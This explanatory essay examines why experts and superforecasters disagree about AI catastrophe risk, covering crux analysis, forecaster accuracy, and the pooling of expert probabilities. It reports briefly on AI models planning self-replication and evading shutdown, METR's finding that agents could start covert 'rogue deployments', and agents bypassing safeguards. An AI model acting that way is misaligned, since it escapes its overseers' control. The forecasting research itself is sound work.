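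Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, the first of which was that the two sides misunderstood each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides. Concerned participants summarized the skeptics' case well, saying that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for high risk are mostly theoretical. Skeptics summarized the opposing case nearly as well, citing rapid progress, commercial pressure and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend).

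However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival also requires many things to go right. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptic group, and some participants thought the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "strong" in one place and "moderate" in another, and "moderate" is the more accurate description.

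### How much is a question worth?

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's forecast on the main question. They turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each crux C, participants estimated the probability that C would happen and the probability of catastrophe U if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of U that each person's answers implied if C did not happen.

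The *value of information* of a crux is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is relative entropy, which also appears in the calibration score. Here it measures how much worse someone who believes p should expect to score by forecasting q instead, when the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. The result equals the expected fall in entropy used earlier to define irreducible uncertainty. Dividing it by the entropy of P(U) gives the crux's value as a share of what a perfect oracle would provide.

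Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and has a crux, an event that would change her forecast, with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she moves to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she moves to 29.7%. (The average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is 25.) The entropy of her forecast, a measure of her uncertainty, is 0.81 bits now and will average 0.77 bits afterwards, so the crux should remove about 5% of her uncertainty. The expected reduction is small because the large change in her forecast is unlikely, and the more likely outcome moves it by only 4.7 percentage points.

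This was typical of the best question for each concerned participant. The typical best question for skeptics was worth about 10% of the maximum, but skeptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

The two groups valued different evidence. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would rise to 5%. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would not affect their forecasts. Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before deployment.

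### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can inform two people without bringing them together. The *value of discrimination* measures how far the answer is expected to reduce their disagreement. If their probabilities of catastrophe are a and b,

disagreement = D(a, b) + D(b, a),

VOD = disagreement now − expected disagreement once the answer is known.

The researchers combine the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds, then use the result to calculate the expected value. A negative VOD means the pair should expect their disagreement to grow.

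An ideal crux is a question where both people agree on what each answer would imply about the risk. Suppose Alice gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so learning the answer would remove about 99% of their disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues found nothing like this. Their best shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The table shows the forecasts from the pair with the median result.

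| | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The skeptic gave the finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant 31.5%, which combine to 22%. Resolving the crux should therefore reduce their disagreement by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure, or about one percentage point of the gap. If evaluators found the abilities, the gap would widen, because the skeptic's forecast would hardly change. The expected convergence comes from the possibility that evaluators don't find them, which would make the concerned participant slightly less worried.

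Rosenberg and colleagues give several reasons why such figures may understate how much evidence could narrow the disagreement. One is that a skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently give himself more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, so even evidence that would change his forecast a lot has a small expected effect. If evaluators found the abilities, the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, while the concerned median would stay at 25%. The ratio between the two groups' odds would fall from 333 to 33, closing two-fifths of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

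The study considered one crux at a time, although several could happen together, and better questions may exist. The years to 2030 are a small part of the period to 2100. Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same words. For example, a skeptic who hears that an AI "evaded shutdown" may imagine a technicality, while a concerned participant imagines a system resisting a government. They might react more alike to the same real event than their answers suggest.

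People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet three of them cited political attention when they lowered their forecasts during the project. The concerned group also estimated the probability of existential catastrophe assuming two AI disasters happened, the second larger than the first. Their median was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour's. With errors this large, the true value of a crux could be well above 5% or close to zero.

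### Has the crux been settled?

No evaluator appears to have announced a finding that meets the crux's terms, which require a model to show all three abilities in real conditions or close simulations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the component skills separately, such as whether a model can obtain its own weights (the numbers that define it) and keep running on new computers.

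The closest result is in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided. METR judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's view that the agents could not have hidden a sizable one from an active investigation, which leaves the third ability, evading shutdown, in doubt.

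METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concerns a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for this danger but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

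The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have asked the 22 participants for new forecasts, so we don't know whether any of this has changed their minds. One skeptic said in 2023 that the three abilities might appear in a form that was "Yes, but only barely". If METR's next finding is that marginal, the two sides could easily disagree about what it means.

Faster-than-expected progress in other abilities would not necessarily bring forecasts of risk much closer either. Another crux was whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. If it happened, the median skeptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

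### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation, that the groups have different long-run expectations, had more support. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median answer to when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and limited deployment of powerful systems.

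Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. These are the median probabilities, which need not add up exactly.

| Period | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

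The near-agreement in the last row comes more from the broader set of outcomes than from the longer period. The groups' medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 began 250 times apart, while their medians for the broader set by the same date are less than five times apart. The groups also worry about different things. The median skeptic put the chance of a collapse in well-being from human misuse of AI by 2100 at 4%, compared with 2% for the median concerned participant. But the median skeptic thought it 600 times less likely than the median concerned participant did that AI would intentionally cause extinction.

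This shows that the skeptics are not simply complacent about AI. It does not make the dispute easier to resolve, because most of the harm they expect would come after 2100, and no one can test that forecast in time.

### Two ways to count the steps

The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The groups also reasoned from these priors in opposite directions. One participant called the skeptics' approach "default-success", because it multiplies the probabilities of everything that has to go wrong, and the concerned approach "default-failure", because it multiplies the probabilities of everything that has to go right. If each list has four independent items, each with a 50% chance, the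 first method gives a 6% chance of catastrophe and the second gives 94%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader objected that this isn't a general worldview unless the same people trust such arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever their temperament. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because its questions were only about AI. A good forecasting record wouldn't identify the better worldview either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that short-run accuracy is so far little help in deciding whose long-run estimates to trust.

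### Searching for better questions

If the 2023 cruxes were weak because people had chosen them badly, a more careful search should find stronger ones. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events with at least a 10% chance that would substantially change that probability. An event could depend on an earlier one, which produced a branching tree. The researchers turned the results into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would change their forecasts.

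Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since the platforms weren't trying to find questions of this kind. The most informative question overall, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The most informative question for 2030, which scored 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year.

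A better search therefore helped, but each question still left at least 93% of these forecasters' uncertainty unresolved. The result comes from eight mostly skeptical people and measures their own uncertainty, not their disagreement with others. As in the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters gave more weight to concrete harm, while experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and whether researchers had solved alignment.

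### Would the pace of progress settle it?

LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 tested whether the speed of AI progress by 2030 is a crux of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers follow.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
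|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose an expert accepts the figures for 2100, considers only these two scenarios and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Her overall forecast would be 4%. Learning the pace of progress would remove about 8% of her uncertainty, more than resolving most of the cruxes above would. The pace will be known in 2030.

But two people who both accept these figures can't differ by more than a factor of five, even if one is certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. The medians in the adversarial collaboration were still more than 160 times apart after eight weeks. The outcomes and the participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but disagreement about the pace of AI probably accounts for a small part of the gap between the most and least worried forecasters.

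Seeing how governments respond to a major AI disaster could also help narrow the disagreement. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a one-in-six chance that forecasters will be able to observe governments' response by 2031.

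## Can accuracy on settled questions show whose long-range AI forecasts to trust?

When new evidence won't get two forecasters to agree in time, a decision-maker can still check which of them has been right more often. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows this check for AI because its participants forecast both the next few years and the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. These questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

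### What the tournament's scores showed

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

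Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

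Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
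| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would be a strong reason to prefer the experts on AI. But all four could reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. They would then count as roughly one observation, favoring the experts by a factor of about 3.

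The superforecasters came closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. If a test included only AI questions, experts' optimism about their own field could look like insight.

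Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, including risk from AI, so weighting participants by accuracy would, on average, barely change the group's estimate of the danger. Skill could still matter, because 38 questions measure it poorly. A measured correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. If the reliability were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, and chance alone could produce a correlation about that large among 169 people.

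### How later forecasts have turned out

AI has also outpaced many of the LEAP panel's forecasts. In its first survey, in summer 2025, the panel forecast scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that can take a mathematician hours or days. The best score then was 19%. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% expected 90% or more. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model has already reached 87% on the same three tiers of problems.

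The two figures are not exactly comparable. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reports in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) that it found errors in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version in June 2026. The corrections raised scores, so Fable 5 might have scored below 87% on the version the panelists had in mind.

Progress was also fast on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point gave only a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%.

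In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so the result represents less progress than the forecast dates suggest.

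The panel also forecast the length of the software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The most striking case is a forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted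 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is roughly 17 million lines of computer code, and two organizations that specialize in such proofs endorsed it the next day.

One such event helps to choose between the panel's high and low forecasts, though it doesn't discredit a forecast of 20%. A quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter had put it at 10% or less, so the proof favors the first group's forecasts over the second's by a factor of five or more.

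Even that comparison depends on how panelists read the question. Some gave low probabilities because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and payment, which would make a prize by 2027 almost impossible however good AI became. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute also wants mathematicians to understand the proof before it pays. A panelist who gave 3% because of the waiting period was forecasting what a prize committee would do, so her answer reveals little about her judgment of AI.

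### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The people in these studies mostly underestimated AI progress, but another group predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

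| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

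In the survey, people who expected machines to overtake humans by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Someone can forecast high benchmark scores and still expect a long wait if she thinks benchmarks measure little of what a job requires.

These forecasters were also much less accurate about AI's effects than about test scores. They underestimated revenue by almost half. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. If skill at forecasting benchmarks doesn't reliably extend to forecasting revenue one year ahead, we have little reason to assume it extends to forecasting extinction by 2100.

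Forecasting a catastrophe requires judgments about whether developers will notice a failing safeguard, how governments will respond to a first accident, and whether people can recover. Benchmark forecasts don't test these judgments. A forecaster can even expect faster technical progress and be less worried about catastrophe. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the skeptics thought AI was more likely to solve a famous mathematics problem soon than the concerned participants did, so the Riemann proof slightly favors the skeptics, who were less worried about catastrophe.

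### Ten surprises or one?

Calibration scores assume that questions are independent, but AI milestones are far from independent. Epoch AI notes that models' results on the survey's benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because the benchmarks all depend on the same underlying ability.

Suppose Gita forecasts ten benchmark scores. Two true answers fall between her 5% and 50% quantiles, four between her 50% and 95% quantiles, and four above her 95% quantiles. If the questions are independent, her calibration score is 0.006, which makes her look badly overconfident. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, then N questions are worth only about

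N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 1/9, Gita's ten questions are worth five and her score is 0.10. With a correlation of 1/3, they are worth two and a half and her score is 0.37. The same forecasts and the same outcomes now give no real evidence against her.

Correlation can also make a poor forecaster look good. Suppose AI progress in each period is equally likely to be fast or slow, and all ten milestones arrive on time if it is fast and none do if it is slow. Fay always gives each milestone a 90% chance, while a colleague who can't predict the pace gives 50%. In a fast period Fay's Brier score is 0.01 and her colleague's is 0.25, so she wins on all ten questions. In a slow period hers is 0.81 and her colleague's is still 0.25. Over many periods Fay averages 0.41, much worse than her colleague, but nobody could learn this from a test covering only 2022 to 2026.

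Prizes can make the problem worse. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large rewards for the top performers can encourage people to report forecasts more extreme than their actual beliefs. When the answers to most questions depend on one cause, the winner is likely to be whoever made the most extreme forecasts in the direction that proved correct.

Forecasting errors are not perfectly correlated, however. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was too high for one benchmark, too low for two and almost exact for FrontierMath. An analyst could use such errors to estimate the correlation instead of treating all AI questions as one question, though doing this well would take several years of surveys.

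### What would a good test for AI forecasters look like?

A good test needs questions whose answers depend on different causes, so that a single surprise about the pace of AI can't decide most of them. Some questions should favor people who expect fast change, and others people who expect delay. The questions should also be as close as possible to the judgments that a forecast of catastrophe requires, including questions about accidents and governments as well as AI's abilities. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* already combines questions about benchmarks with ones about revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps its users.

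The following examples could all be settled by early 2028.

| Subject | Possible calibration question | Problem to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How many of the 68 open problems in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark will AI have solved by the end of 2027? | The benchmark may change, so the rules should name a version. |
| Adoption | What share of mathematics preprints posted in August 2027 will acknowledge the use of AI? | Authors may stop mentioning a tool that everyone uses. |
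| Incidents | In how many cases in 2027 will a large AI developer report that an agent bypassed its safeguards? | More reports may mean more openness, so an outside panel should also count cases. |
| Policy | How many US states will pass a law in 2027 that requires outside testing of advanced AI? | The rules should define "outside testing" before anyone answers. |

The answer to the second question has changed fast enough to test forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

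Institutions can also make a question hard to score by changing their categories. The 2025 survey asked about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April. Vague verbs cause the same problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that opposition to data centers would sway some elections in 2026. Opponents won primaries, but the reviewers could not tell whether the issue had decided any later races, so they marked the prediction as partly right.

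That review also illustrates why the answers should be probabilities or quantiles. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A 48% success rate would be excellent for predictions the writers considered 20% likely and poor for ones they considered 90% likely.

Precise wording can also skew a test of forecasters. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI, scored ten of her predictions for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By August, AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics but nowhere near able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. She had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks this also makes them easier for AI. A test made up of such tasks would overstate general progress and favor people like Fay. Partly for this reason, Cotra doesn't think early surprises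 should automatically raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes.

By Cooke's calculations, a reliable test needs about 20 independent questions. If results on the same subject have a correlation of 0.2, 60 questions about a single subject would count as fewer than five independent ones. Five questions on each of 12 subjects would count as about 21 if results from different subjects had a correlation of only 0.02. The subjects might be mathematics, programming, robotics, company revenue, use at work, new drugs, electricity demand, accidents, cyberattacks, legislation, court rulings and public opinion.

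The result is sensitive to the assumed correlations. If the correlation between subjects were 0.05, the 60 questions would be only as informative as about 13 independent ones. Spreading them over several years would help, because the pace of progress may vary from year to year. LEAP panelists answer about 60 questions a year, so that number is realistic for a standing panel, though not for a single workshop.

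The tournament's next large set of questions will be settled in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Unlike questions settled within a year, this set will show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about the century from other forecasters.

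### Why test at all?

Decision-makers who don't test forecasters usually rely on reputation. As evidence about catastrophe, reputation has all the weaknesses of such tests and fewer checks. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a group of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. In June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about any of them. LEAP panelists cited the first statement to support high forecasts and the second to support low ones. Both men had outstanding credentials, and a reader could not have learned from those credentials that a proof was 17 months away.

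A track record can mislead as well. Murphy and colleagues had earlier accuracy scores for some members of the public, and found that the less accurate ones tended to expect faster progress on the Millennium Prize Problems. A decision-maker who had listened only to the more accurate forecasters would have been slightly more surprised by the Riemann proof. But the proof is a single event, and the correlations across the survey's questions were weak, none stronger than 0.27.

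The tests separated the tournament's participants from the general public by a wide margin but could not rank the participants among themselves. This suggests using the tests to screen forecasters. Someone whose 90% ranges miss half the answers across a dozen unrelated subjects has probably misjudged her uncertainty about catastrophe too, so an analyst has good reason to give her forecasts less weight. But calibration scores of 0.3 and 0.6 are no reason to prefer one forecaster to another, even if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% and the other at 4%.

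## Should experts' probabilities be combined for events that have never happened?

If tests can't show whether to trust the forecaster who gives a 40% chance of catastrophe or the one who gives 4%, an analyst could average the two numbers and report 22%. Some critics object only to the averaging. Others think neither forecaster should have given a number, in which case no way of combining the numbers would help.

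### Can anyone forecast an event with no precedent?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on a probability that nobody can justify. An insurer can base a probability on past accidents, and an astronomer can base one on an asteroid's calculated orbit. For an AI catastrophe, there is no record of similar events and no theory that yields a number, so forecasters have only their own judgment, which nobody can check against past cases.

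Counting smaller accidents doesn't make up for the lack of past cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would also describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

Research on expertise gives further grounds for doubt. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, list ten conditions under which experts tend to do well, such as repetitive tasks, problems they can break into parts and, above all, quick feedback. They judged that forecasts of human-level AI clearly met only one of these conditions, which is that people expect some errors. Among 95 such forecasts made since 1950, differences of 50 years were common. The paper also reported that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts', but AI Impacts later traced that result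 to a spreadsheet error.

The usual reply is that somebody has to decide anyway. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses their case to argue that officials have to work with contested and imprecise probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. If a safeguard is worth buying only when the risk is above 10%, a government that declines to buy it is acting as if the risk were lower. The case against restricting AI also depends on unreliable forecasts, since anyone who thinks restrictions would do more harm than good is making a forecast too.

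This reply shows that someone has to make a judgment, but not that a panel's judgment is any good. Morgan warns that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on individual and social behavior. Pooling forecasts can't create that ability, because it cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share. By the same formula as for correlated calibration questions, if any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of a 20-person average is 72% of one forecaster's, and that of a 1,000-person average is 71%.

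### When experts use rival models

Morgan would use individual experts' forecasts but thinks it is generally better not to combine them. If the experts have very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) concludes that it rarely is. Keith suggests looking for policies that can adapt as evidence comes in, or using scenarios to show the range of possibilities.

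Suppose the forecaster at 40% expects AI systems to escape their developers' control, and thinks a year's delay would halve the risk to 20%. The forecaster at 4% fears that a less careful rival would take the lead, and thinks the same delay would raise the risk to 10%. The average risk is 22% without the delay and 15% with it. These averages are the right comparison for a decision-maker who finds both models equally credible and has only these two options. But someone who sees only the averages won't know that the forecasters disagree about whether delay helps. Because of that disagreement, it might be worth finding out which model is right, or looking for a safeguard that works under both.

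Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that pooling the steps of an argument separately causes another problem. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that AI will surpass people this century and a 40% chance that this would cause a catastrophe. Another gives 30% and 2%. Their forecasts of catastrophe are 36% and 0.6%, which average 18.3%. Averaging each step first gives 60% × 21%, or 12.6%. That calculation mixes one expert's timeline with the other's estimate of the risk, a combination neither believes in. Morgan's rule against feeding pooled distributions into a nonlinear model guards against this kind of mistake.

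A simple average also gives a theory more weight the more supporters it has on the panel. Ha-Duong (2008), in *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model*, argues that a theory's weight should depend on its merits instead. Ha-Duong sorted Morgan and Keith's 16 climate experts into four schools of thought by the shape of their forecasts, and converted each forecast into a looser statement of what the expert considered possible. The method combines the views within a school without counting shared evidence twice. When it combines the schools, it assumes only that at least one is right.

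A simple average of the experts' probabilities gave an 11% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. Ha-Duong's method, which groups the experts into schools of thought, gave a range from 0%, the minimum probability the evidence supports, to 61%, the maximum it allows. Merging two of the schools cut the maximum to 15%, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst groups the experts. One school consisted of a single expert who expected almost no warming, and the range for a sensitivity below 1.5 °C was 0% to 100%, which is uninformative.

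Refusing to combine forecasts is also risky. *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* argues for pooling on the basic ground that a decision-maker who consults several experts has to combine their answers before using them in a formal analysis. If analysts don't combine them, officials will do it in their heads, and Ha-Duong expects them to favor the results that suit their interests. An analyst can reduce the risks of both pooling and not pooling by publishing a pooled forecast next to the individual ones, with the model behind each.

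### What if the argument itself is wrong?

A very small probability is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of an outcome X is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument, A, is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

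One test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic, and that the chance of disaster would be one in a million if there were a mistake. The total chance of disaster is then about one in a billion, and the 10⁻⁴⁰ adds almost nothing to it.

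Forecasts about AI are much higher, but the same formula can still matter. Suppose a skeptic's argument implies a 0.1% risk. She admits a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case she would put the risk at 10%. Her forecast should then be about 0.6%, six times as high. The same allowance would lower a 40% forecast only to 38.5%. If both forecasters made this allowance for the first time, the ratio between their forecasts would fall from 400 to about 65 without any new evidence.

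However, the 10% is a guess, and a flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Some skeptics may also have already allowed for such flaws. So the formula is a reason to question extremely low forecasts, but it doesn't show how far to raise them.

Whether pooling helps here depends on why the experts agree. Two independent arguments for safety, each with a 5% chance of being flawed, have only a 0.25% chance of both being flawed. If ten experts all rely on one such argument, the chance that it is flawed is still 5%.

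### Who counts as an expert?

People disagree about whether the relevant experts on AI catastrophe are those who build AI, those who study its risks or those who forecast well in general. Status is a poor way to choose among them. William Sutherland and Mark Burgman point out in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* that studies routinely find highly regarded experts no better than novices at making judgments.

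Morgan selects experts to cover every major perspective in a field rather than to form a representative sample. This shows the range of opinion well but makes an average hard to interpret. Suppose everyone in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had given their group's final median, which was 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the other. A panel with equal numbers from each group would average 10%, and a panel with one concerned member in ten would average 2.1%. The organizers could change the average about fivefold just by choosing whom to invite. This objection applies only to the pooled number, not to the individual forecasts.

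### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of catastrophe can also help to prevent one because, as Beard and colleagues note, people who take a threat more seriously may do more to reduce it. For simplicity, they assume that efforts to reduce risk will continue at about their present level, but they suspect that this assumption usually overstates the danger.

The problem affects both individual and pooled forecasts, and experts may handle it differently without saying so. Beard and colleagues describe interviews in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. Many first rejected the idea. After he asked them to work out what such a disease would have to be like, most gave usable estimates that roughly agreed. One still called such an outbreak impossible, but only because he expected public health measures to succeed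 every time. His forecast therefore depended on the government response as well as the disease. Asking for the risk under each of several stated policies would have revealed this.

### Ranges and measures of ignorance

A single probability can fail to show how little a person knows. Someone might give heads a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for a coin of unknown bias, yet much prefer to bet on the fair one. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* cites work in decision theory showing that subjective probabilities can't always capture what an expert knows. A range can show the difference, for example 50% for the fair coin and 10% to 90% for the other.

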